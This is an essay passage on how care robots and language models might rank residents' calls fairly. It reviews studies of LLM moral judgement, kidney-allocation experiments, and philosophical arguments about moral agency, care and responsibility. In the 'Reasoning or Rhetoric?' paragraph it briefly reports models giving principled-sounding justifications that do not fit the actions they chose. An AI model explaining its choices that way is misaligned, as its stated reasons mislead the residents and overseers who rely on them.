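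The models in both experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. Zhu and Lazar used newer models to re-examine MoReBench, a set of 1,000 dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis should contain. Leading models' answers had met only about 60% to 75% of the criteria. Zhu and Lazar thought this was unfair because it compared the models' essays with the philosophers' checklists. When they asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas, the models' checklists covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were more specific than the benchmark's own instructions allowed. After they rewrote those criteria, the average score for the models' essays rose from 71% to 89%.

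This is good evidence that current models can identify the considerations relevant to a written dilemma, but weaker evidence that they reason well. GPT-5.4 proposed the rewritten criteria and another language model reviewed them, and a broader criterion is easier to meet. No philosopher's essay was available for comparison, so nobody knows what score a careful human would get. Listing the right considerations is also apparently much easier than giving them the right weight each time. Small models did nearly as well at writing checklists, and Mistral 7B covered 86% of the philosophers' points, yet a version of the same model was inconsistent about whom a hotel or museum robot should help first.

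### Irrelevant details and impressive reasons

A care robot will meet many details that should not affect its decisions. Zhu and Lazar report that Shaw and colleagues shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30% by adding irrelevant emotional context, even in cases with little ambiguity. If Mrs Vega's call reached the model with a note that the caregiver had just had bad news from home, the note might change whom the robot helped first.

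A model's ratings can correlate strongly with human ratings and still be consistently biased. Grizzard and colleagues found that ChatGPT did not replicate human moral judgements even where the two correlated. If nurses rate four choices 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 5 and a model rates them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is perfect, but the model's rating is always one point lower. This bias would not change which choice ranks highest, but it could cause extra calls if the robot calls a caregiver whenever a rating drops below 3.

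A good moral explanation does not guarantee a good choice either. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified the moral explanations of 13 models by the stages that psychologists use to describe moral development. Nearly all the explanations used the language of the two highest stages, which appeal to general principles and which few human adults reach. This held whatever the model's size and however the researchers phrased the prompt. Some models also gave justifications that did not fit the actions they chose. A robot might tell Mr Holt that everyone deserves equal concern and then skip his room for the third time. The study proposes testing models on dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding answer supports the wrong action, to see whether they still choose the right one.

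### Who gets the kidney

Language models' choices in kidney allocation can be compared directly with human ones because researchers have already put the same cases to people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave models 14 choices between patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. Like most people, the models favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. They were much less consistent about dependants, as some preferred the patient with more, while Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the one with fewer.

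The models also gave much more uniform answers. Across the 14 cases, 17% of people's choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's. Some of this difference is expected because the researchers asked each model the same questions 60 times and compared its answers with those of a whole population. One person's answers would also vary less than a population's. But if hundreds of care homes used the same model, the residents it tended to rank second would come second in all of them. When the researchers added the option of tossing a coin, the models seldom chose it. Further training on a small number of human decisions brought the models' choices closer to people's and made them express indecision more often, but their uncertainty still did not fully match people's.

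Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found almost the opposite about coin tosses. They tested 12 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, on cases in which two patients needed a kidney and one had drunk heavily, taken drugs, smoked or eaten badly. People and models gave nearly the same average rating for that patient's responsibility for the behaviour, 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient. The models mostly chose random allocation, and their answers described deciding by the patient's behaviour as unfair. With extended reasoning, the models' responsibility ratings moved closer to people's, but their allocations, if anything, moved further away.

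Models in one study favoured lighter drinkers and hardly ever tossed a coin, while models in the other refused to count heavy drinking against anyone. The difference is puzzling, but the studies used different models, and Hosseini and colleagues drew attention to blame by stating that one patient got the treatment because of the other's behaviour. They also found that the models were much less willing than people to say that a patient was "at fault" for going without a kidney, but differed less from people when asked whether the patient was "responsible".

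These studies separate agreement on a verdict from agreement on one of the steps leading to it, but neither shows who is right. Suppose Mrs Vega had pushed her walking frame away after staff told her to keep it close. Most people might think she should wait, and a robot that matched their judgement would leave her at risk of a fall as a penalty for being stubborn. Random choice is easier to defend as fair when two patients need a kidney equally, but it would be a poor way to choose between preventing a likely fall and bringing someone a bottle of water. Comparing a model's verdicts with people's can show that they differ, but someone still has to examine the reasons on both sides.

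### Testing competence as well as answers

In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral *performance*, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral *competence*, which is giving them for appropriate reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises their main worry as the *facsimile problem*, which is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two further difficulties from the same article: moral judgement involves many interacting considerations, some of them irrelevant, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints instead of one stable one. For example, it might defend Mrs Vega's privacy on Kantian grounds one day and override it on utilitarian grounds the next, and either answer could look acceptable on its own.

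Researchers have proposed different tests. Kilov and colleagues' five tasks assess the quality of the reasoning but still need human judges. Henselmans and colleagues ask whether a model's justification survives criticism. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes testing for structural conditions that a competent agent's judgements should meet, without using human answers as the standard. This would postpone the choice between ethicists, nurses and residents, but people would still have to decide which values a coherent robot should follow.

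A home could try a modest version of such a test by changing one detail of the evening at a time. If the staff swap the residents' names, room numbers or ages while their needs stay the same, the robot's choice should follow the needs. If they put the walking frame back beside Mrs Vega's bed, her priority should fall. They could then add details that nobody had planned for, such as a wet floor or a second resident in the room, and see whether the robot responds to the ones that matter. This would test the robot's reasons through its behaviour rather than its own explanations. A robot that consistently put pain before the danger of a fall could still pass, so the nurses and residents would have to judge whether they could accept that ranking.

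## Whether a machine can hold a notion of fairness or only apply it

Suppose the home's robot passed every test of this kind. It went to Mrs Vega when her walking frame was out of reach and to Mr Holt when it wasn't, whatever names and ages the staff gave them. Mr Holt could still say that the robot has no idea what fairness is and only runs a program that other people consider fair. Whether he is right depends on what it takes to hold a notion of fairness.

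### Five meanings of holding a notion

The phrase can mean any of the following:

- *Acting on it reliably.* The robot helps residents in a fair order, night after night.
- *Representing it.* Something in the robot stands for fairness, or for the facts that make an order fair, and affects what the robot does.
- *Extending it to new cases.* The robot copes with a situation nobody prepared it for, such as a resident who wants to give her turn to a friend.
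- *Acting for its reasons.* The robot goes to Mrs Vega because she might fall, and treats that danger as a reason to go.
- *Caring about the people concerned.* It matters to the robot what happens to Mrs Vega and Mr Holt.

People can have some of these without the others. A housing official may apply a waiting list fairly for years without caring about anyone on it. A nurse may care about all her patients and still divide her time among them unfairly.

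| Design | Acts on it reliably | Represents it | Extends it to new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | Yes, if the order of calling is a fair order | No, it stores only times | No |
| Vulnerability weight | Only if its estimates are right | As a number for each resident | Only to cases its variables describe |
| Minimum service rate | Yes, over many visits | As a guaranteed share | No |
| Principle learned with GenEth | Nobody has tested it on fairness | Not so far, though an ethicist could add the duty | To new combinations of scores |
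| Negotiation between profiles | Yes, by the users' own ranks | As each user's ranking of other people's claims | To new pairs of users |
| Language model | No, since a change of wording can change its choice | In some form that staff cannot inspect | Often, but unpredictably |

The designs staff can inspect most easily are also the least flexible. A vulnerability weight is easy to find in the program, but it doesn't determine what the robot should do when a resident wants to give away her turn. A language model could probably suggest something sensible in that case, but staff couldn't find the rule behind the suggestion or count on getting the same one next time.

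None of these designs clearly acts for the reasons of fairness, and none cares about anyone. Philosophers disagree about how much that matters.

### What the functional view claims

On the functional view, a machine needs neither consciousness nor concern to count as a limited kind of moral agent. In an early classification of ethical machines, the philosopher James Moor placed the *full* ethical agent above the explicit ethical agent and gave the average adult as his example. Misselhorn describes a full moral agent as conscious, free, responsible, and able to justify its judgements and deal with moral problems of any sort. She doesn't claim that care robots have any of these qualities.

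Misselhorn places functional agents at the conventional level of moral development, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's three levels only as a rough guide. At the preconventional level, people obey to avoid punishment or gain a reward. At the conventional level, they follow the norms of their society, and at the postconventional level, they judge those norms by principles. A language model can sound postconventional without acting on the principles it cites.

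Misselhorn adds that a functional agent is moral only in relation to human purposes and interpretations. ChatGPT has never come across an apple, so its sentence "apples are healthy" has meaning only because its readers know what apples are. Likewise, the vulnerability weight of 1.5 concerns fairness only because the care home uses it for that. If a programmer replaced the word "frail" with "premium guest", the same arithmetic would help a hotel serve its best-paying customers first.

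People also depend on a shared practice for the meaning of their words, but a nurse who received the hotel's list could notice that it was no longer about need, while the program would carry on as before. On the functional view, then, a robot can apply fairness, represent it and extend it a little, but the people around it supply the understanding that makes it fairness.

### Whether rules can capture fairness

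Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to autonomous weapons that bear on this view. One is that nobody can codify moral judgement, so no set of rules would let a machine calculate the right answer in every case. They point out that even philosophers who believe in moral principles leave room for judgement. John Stuart Mill thought that every rule of conduct needs exceptions. Brad Hooker, who defends a morality of rules, accepts that seeing whether a rule applies can take sensitivity and imagination.

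A care robot might follow the rule that it should go first to the resident whom a delay would harm most. A dying resident presses her button because she doesn't want to be alone. She is in no pain and cannot fall, so a program that measures harm by falls and pain puts her last. The home can add a rule about dying residents, but then it has to decide whether the rule covers a resident who wrongly believes she is dying, and so on.

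Misselhorn replies that a robot needs principles only for its own job. This reply works well for medication reminders but less well for call buttons, which residents may press for any reason. The simplest form of the objection does not apply to a robot that learns from cases, since nobody has to write its rules. But such a robot may have learned only what past cases had in common, and the dying resident may not resemble any of them.

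The robot could also pass unusual cases to the caregiver. This reduces the harm a missing rule can cause, but the robot still has to recognise that a case is unusual. Some are easy to recognise, such as a call with no known cause. Others look ordinary to anyone who lacks the relevant judgement, and the robot will handle those wrongly without alerting anybody.

Incomplete rules are a reason for caution, but not proof that a robot should have no rules about need. The queue would also put the dying resident last if she called last, and a tired caregiver might do the same. The home needs to know which arrangement leads to fewer serious mistakes, and it can't learn that from the argument about codification.

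### Acting for the right reasons

The other objection would remain even if the robot always went to the right room. Purves and his co-authors hold that a machine cannot act for moral reasons. On an account they take from T. M. Scanlon, doing so requires something like a belief that a fact counts in favour of an action. On another, from Mark Schroeder, the fact must strike the person as important, so that they find themselves thinking about it. Purves and his co-authors argue that artificial intelligence can meet neither condition.

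They compare the machine to a sociopathic soldier who is unmoved by moral reasons. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to fight, even if he obeyed the laws of war. Some sociopaths do get into armies, but failing to keep them all out is different from deciding to recruit them in large numbers. The equivalent in a care home would be an assistant who always went to the right room but was indifferent to what happened there.

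The robot's choice depends on the danger to Mrs Vega. If someone puts the frame beside her bed, the robot goes to Mr Holt. In that sense the danger explains the choice, as it would explain a good nurse's. But a thermostat's behaviour also depends on the cold, and nobody thinks it regards the cold as a reason for heating. The robot takes account of more facts and weighs them against each other, which makes it more useful than a thermostat but not obviously a different kind of thing.

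A stronger reply is that the reasons can belong to people. The managers gave falls a high weight because falls injure residents, and the robot carries out their decision. Mrs Vega gets help for the right reason, although the reason is not the robot's. This reply works well for a formula that somebody approved after thinking about cases like hers, but less well for a language model whose priorities nobody chose, and for cases the managers never considered.

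Purves and colleagues claim only that there is a strong reason against letting machines make life-or-death decisions. They accept that other reasons could outweigh it, for instance if the machines made significantly fewer mistakes. They distinguish moral mistakes from empirical and practical ones, and think the benefit of driverless cars would come from avoiding the latter. In the corridor, a robot with good sensors may make fewer empirical mistakes than a person, such as not noticing that the walking frame has rolled away, but good sensors won't prevent the moral mistake of ranking a bottle of water above a likely fall.

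Leaving a frail woman to walk alone might be a life-or-death decision, but fetching the water hardly is. The objection therefore has some force when the robot ranks calls, and much less when it carries out an errand that someone has already approved.

### Whether a robot can answer for a decision

If a nurse leaves Mr Holt in pain, he can ask her why. She can explain, admit she was wrong and apologise, and he can decide whether to forgive her. A robot can tell him which rule it applied and play a recorded apology, but it cannot accept blame. Andreas Matthias introduced the term *responsibility gap* for cases where a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. Robert Sparrow used the idea to argue against autonomous weapons. Purves and colleagues mention a matching *merit gap*, where there is nobody to praise when a machine does well, and consider it much less serious.

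The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests that engineers could build part of what is missing. It argues that autonomous military robots are certain to make some mistakes, so they should be able to interpret human blame and respond appropriately. A care robot with this ability might detect Mr Holt's anger, connect it with the earlier wait and rank the next call differently.

That would serve one purpose of blame, which is to correct behaviour. But like learning from approval, it would favour residents who complain over Mrs Vega, who blames nobody. And when Mr Holt demands an answer, he may want, besides better service, somebody to acknowledge that he had a claim and that they neglected it, which a robot that only updates its settings doesn't do.

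### The case against building moral machines

Aimee van Wynsberghe, who developed the care-centred design method, doubts that anyone should build robots to reason morally. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) reject all the reasons that machine ethicists have offered for doing so. They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons morally about a situation, beyond matters of safety and security, without real-time input from a human user.

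| Reason for building them | Objection |
|---|---|
| Robots will inevitably face moral situations | A machine can be in a moral situation without having a moral role, like a therapy dog in a care home |
| They would do less harm | A guard on a lawnmower and a sensor on a lift door prevent harm too, and they belong to safety |
| Complex robots behave unpredictably | People can restrict where such robots work, as the game of Go restricts AlphaGo |
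| The public would trust them | It is inconsistent to expect a machine to be unpredictable and also to trust it |
| They could refuse immoral requests | It is often unclear what is right, as when an old person asks for a fourth glass of wine |
| They would reason better than people | Nobody has an agreed standard for judging this, and people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the skill |
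| Building them would help us understand morality | Ethical theories have little to do with how people actually reason, which depends on emotion, circumstances and evolution |

The objection about moral roles is the most important one for the care home. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the example of Corti, a program that checks emergency callers' breathing and speech for signs of a heart attack. Lives depend on these calls, but the program only informs the operator, who makes the decision. They conclude that researchers should study moral machines, but they propose a moratorium on selling robots claimed to have ethical reasoning skills and put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build them.

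Part of the disagreement is about words. In a reply to the critique, Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019) count a machine as an artificial moral agent if its makers designed it either to behave ethically or merely to avoid unethical consequences. Many of the safe robots that van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend would qualify under the second condition. These two critics would reply that calling a robot a moral agent is harmful because it encourages people to believe that the robot cares about them. That is a fair objection to how robots are marketed, and a home could easily meet it by calling its robot a call-ranking system.

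The disagreement about roles is substantive. Corti can leave the decision to the operator because the operator is on the line, but the night caregiver is on another floor. If both calls wait for her, Mrs Vega sets off without her frame. If the robot goes to either room, it has determined who gets help first. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right that this isn't inevitable, since the home could employ a second caregiver. But as long as it doesn't, the robot has that role, whether or not anyone intended it.

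Making the robot safe doesn't solve the problem either. Padded arms and a good obstacle sensor make it harmless in both rooms, but they don't determine which room it should enter. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins themselves insist that ethics is more than safety. That supports giving the robot an explicit, reviewable rule about whose need counts for more, even if nobody calls the robot moral.

The moratorium would keep a care robot marketed as capable of moral reasoning off the market but allow one that answers calls in the order they arrive, even though that rule also determines who waits. A maker could avoid the moratorium by selling the first robot without the claim. Requiring makers to publish and justify the rule their robots use to rank calls would cover both.

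AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* takes almost the opposite position about more general machines, arguing that a machine must make its own moral judgements to be both generally intelligent and good. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's advice to restrict the context is reasonable for a robot that only carries water and ranks calls, but it becomes harder to follow as makers add conversation, medication and night-time monitoring to the same machine.

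### A carer who cannot be affected

Several writers on care accept that robots can be useful but deny that they can care. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, find it plausible that robots will lack mental capacities, such as empathy, that human moral decisions require, including decisions about how to distribute benefits and burdens. Respess (2026), in *Care Norms and Carebots*, describes empathy as "a felt acknowledgment of mutual vulnerability", so a machine that merely displays the right emotion at the right time doesn't have it. If such displays were enough, Respess argues, we might have to approve of a sociopath who was good at acting.

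Kimani (2026), in *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, applies Joan Tronto's four phases of care to machines. When a machine takes part, noticing a need becomes sensing, taking responsibility becomes oversight, competence becomes optimisation and responsiveness becomes automatic feedback. A dispensing machine can deliver the right drug in the right dose without noticing that the patient is more confused than yesterday. A patient can move or trouble a nurse, and that feeling can change how the nurse treats the patient afterwards. A robot can register a patient's distress and produce a soothing reply, but it "cannot be affected in return".

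One of Kimani's examples isolates this difference. A robot detects that a person with dementia is agitated and calms them with sounds and movements, exactly as its makers intended. Kimani thinks that the work a human carer would have done to understand the person is still missing, and that the good result makes this loss hard to see.

Andtfolk and Estman (2026), in *Social Assistive Robots in Healthcare*, similarly conclude that robots may support caring but cannot take part in it. They draw on the nursing theorist Katie Eriksson's account of *caritative caring*, which treats care as a compassionate response to another person's suffering. Eriksson describes it in seven categories: human dignity, the care relationship, invitation, responsibility, virtue, duty and ethical freedom. A robot can protect some of the conditions of dignity, for example by keeping a resident safe or helping her do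 things for herself. But according to Andtfolk and Estman, it cannot affirm her dignity, invite her into a relationship or freely choose what is good for her.

If caring requires compassion and responsibility by definition, this conclusion follows, and no improvement in robots could change it. Andtfolk and Estman acknowledge this and argue that the meaning of caring should not shift to fit what machines can do. But their definition doesn't show that Mrs Vega is worse off when a robot walks with her to the bathroom. To show that, they would need evidence about what happens to her, or an argument that a carer's compassion is good for her even when she can't notice any difference.

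The claim is also weaker for fairness than for care. A carer who can be moved may favour the resident she likes and give Mr Holt less of her time after he has been rude. A robot has no favourites unless it acquires them from its data or its designers. But somebody who has lain awake in pain knows what Mr Holt is complaining about, and may realise that the rule treats him badly before anyone has measured it. It seems that a fair rule can be applied without being affected in this way, though being affected helps in noticing that a rule is unfair.

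### Judging care by what residents receive

A rival view holds that good care is whatever does the recipient good. If Mrs Vega gets to the bathroom safely, feels at ease and wants the same help tomorrow, it doesn't matter whether the helper felt anything. Her own feelings still count on this view, because they are part of the result. Kimani cites studies in which patients rated machine-written replies as highly empathetic but trusted them less and found them less satisfying once they knew the source. Part of what these patients want from care is a carer who can be affected.

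*Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care* (Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues, 2023) reviews 18 studies of humanoid robots in residential homes, all of which reported the experiences of both residents and caregivers. The robots often cheered people up and gave them something to talk about. One isolated resident who felt abandoned by his family grew strongly attached to a robot doll. A monitoring robot made night staff less tired, and some caregivers who disliked leading exercises in public were glad to let a robot do it.

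Another resident appreciated a robot that greeted him by name every day, and said that no one at the care centre responded to him in that way. However, the review's list of studies shows that a person was controlling the robot's conversations remotely. The resident may have been enjoying human attention through the robot, which makes his case weaker evidence that a carer need not be capable of being affected.

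The failures are easier to interpret. One man told a robot he worried that a nurse had given him the wrong dose of medicine, and its answer dismissed his concern. A woman talked about traumatic memories that some songs had brought back, and the robot kept playing music that made her sad. When robots misheard commands, some residents blamed themselves. Yuan and colleagues found no evidence that any of the robots could take responsibility for care on their own.

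These cases don't decide between the two views, because the robots fell short on either one. The worried man needed reassurance and didn't get it, whatever one thinks of the robot's inner life. To separate the views, researchers would need a robot that noticed such worries and responded well but felt nothing. They would then have to ask residents who knew it felt nothing whether anything was missing. The studies date from 2006 to 2022, so they provide little evidence about how well newer robots hold a conversation.

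The review casts doubt on the hope, which Andtfolk and Estman share, that robots free staff for human contact. A caregiver had to type the words for the robot Zora to speak, and a group activity took two members of staff, one for the robot and one for the residents. In another study, a robot accompanied a walking group of people with dementia at a fixed speed along a fixed route, although the residents walked at different speeds and their condition changed from day to day. Some caregivers compared the robot to an additional patient. Yuan and colleagues chose the older studies less systematically than the newer ones, however. They also looked only at humanoid robots in care homes, and a simple delivery robot might well save time.

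### Deciding activity by activity

If only some kinds of help need a human being, a home can use robots for the others. *When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015) proposes looking at the point of each activity. An activity is *goal-directed* if its point lies outside it, as the point of surgery is to restore a patient's health. It is *practice-oriented* if its point lies mainly in doing it, as with spending an evening with friends. A machine improves a goal-directed activity if it reaches the goal more safely, but sending a machine in one's place doesn't improve an evening with friends.

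Most care combines a practical task with human contact. When a nurse lifts a patient from a bed into a wheelchair, the move itself should be safe and efficient, but the nurse can also look the patient in the eye, notice a change in their condition and earn their trust. A patient who thinks of lifting as transport may reasonably prefer a machine, and one who values the contact may reasonably refuse it, so Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe would normally let patients choose. They acknowledge that a nursing home cannot grant every preference, and they warn that patients will have no real choice if cheap robots replace the staff whom some of them want.

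Sometimes the parts can be physically separated. Nurses on a children's cancer ward collect urine samples to test for traces of chemotherapy. The drugs can pass through the skin, and nurses often have no time to put on protective clothing. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe describe a robot that would do only the dangerous part. It would travel to the room, wait for a nurse to confirm that she was there, collect the sample from the toilet or waste bin, and return to her. She would decide whether to send it to the laboratory or have the robot analyse it, and she would remain accountable for getting the result to the oncologist.

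The evening's tasks in the care home divide in a similar way:

| Activity | Goal-directed part | Part that may need a person |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing Mr Holt his water | The bottle reaches him | Noticing that his pain is worse than usual |
| Going with Mrs Vega to the bathroom | She gets there without a fall | Sparing her embarrassment and hearing what worries her |
| Choosing whom to help first | Help goes where it does most good | Considering each resident's claim and answering for the choice |

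The last row is the hardest. Mr Holt can decide for himself whether a machine may bring his water, but ranking his call against Mrs Vega's affects her too, so he can't decide alone whether a machine may do it. If he accepts a robot's ranking and she wants a person to decide, the home can't satisfy both. The approach explains why they disagree but doesn't settle which description should prevail, so the home has to decide and give its reasons.

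The home could still separate collecting the facts from deciding, as on the cancer ward. The robot would collect facts such as the position of the frame and how long each resident had waited, then propose an order. The caregiver would confirm or change it on her handset. If she didn't respond within a minute, the robot would follow the home's standing rule, and a manager would review the case the next day.

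### Who remains responsible

Letting the caregiver make the final decision is risky. Kimani uses Madeleine Elish's term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a failure that began elsewhere in a system. Elish and Tim Hwang found this pattern in lawsuits over aircraft autopilots, where the machine had taken over some of the control but the nearest human was still held accountable. A caregiver who taps "confirm" on forty proposals a night, with no time to check them, would be in the same position.

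Andtfolk and Estman leave responsibility with caregivers, designers and institutions together. Kimani objects that when everyone in a network is responsible, no particular person may feel that a particular resident is their concern. The remedy is to divide the responsibility in advance, according to what each party could have foreseen and changed:

| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
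| The bed sensor often misses light people, and the maker knew | The maker |
| The rule gave the danger of a fall too little weight | The managers who approved the rule |
| One caregiver had to cover the whole building | The home, and whoever sets its budget |
| The caregiver saw a clear warning, had time to act and ignored it | The caregiver |

Some failures will fit none of these rows, particularly if the home uses a language model whose choices nobody could have predicted. Even then, somebody decided to let it rank calls and can answer for that decision. When Mr Holt complains in the morning, the staff should take him to the manager who approved the ranking. The manager can explain it, apologise if it was wrong and change it before the next night.
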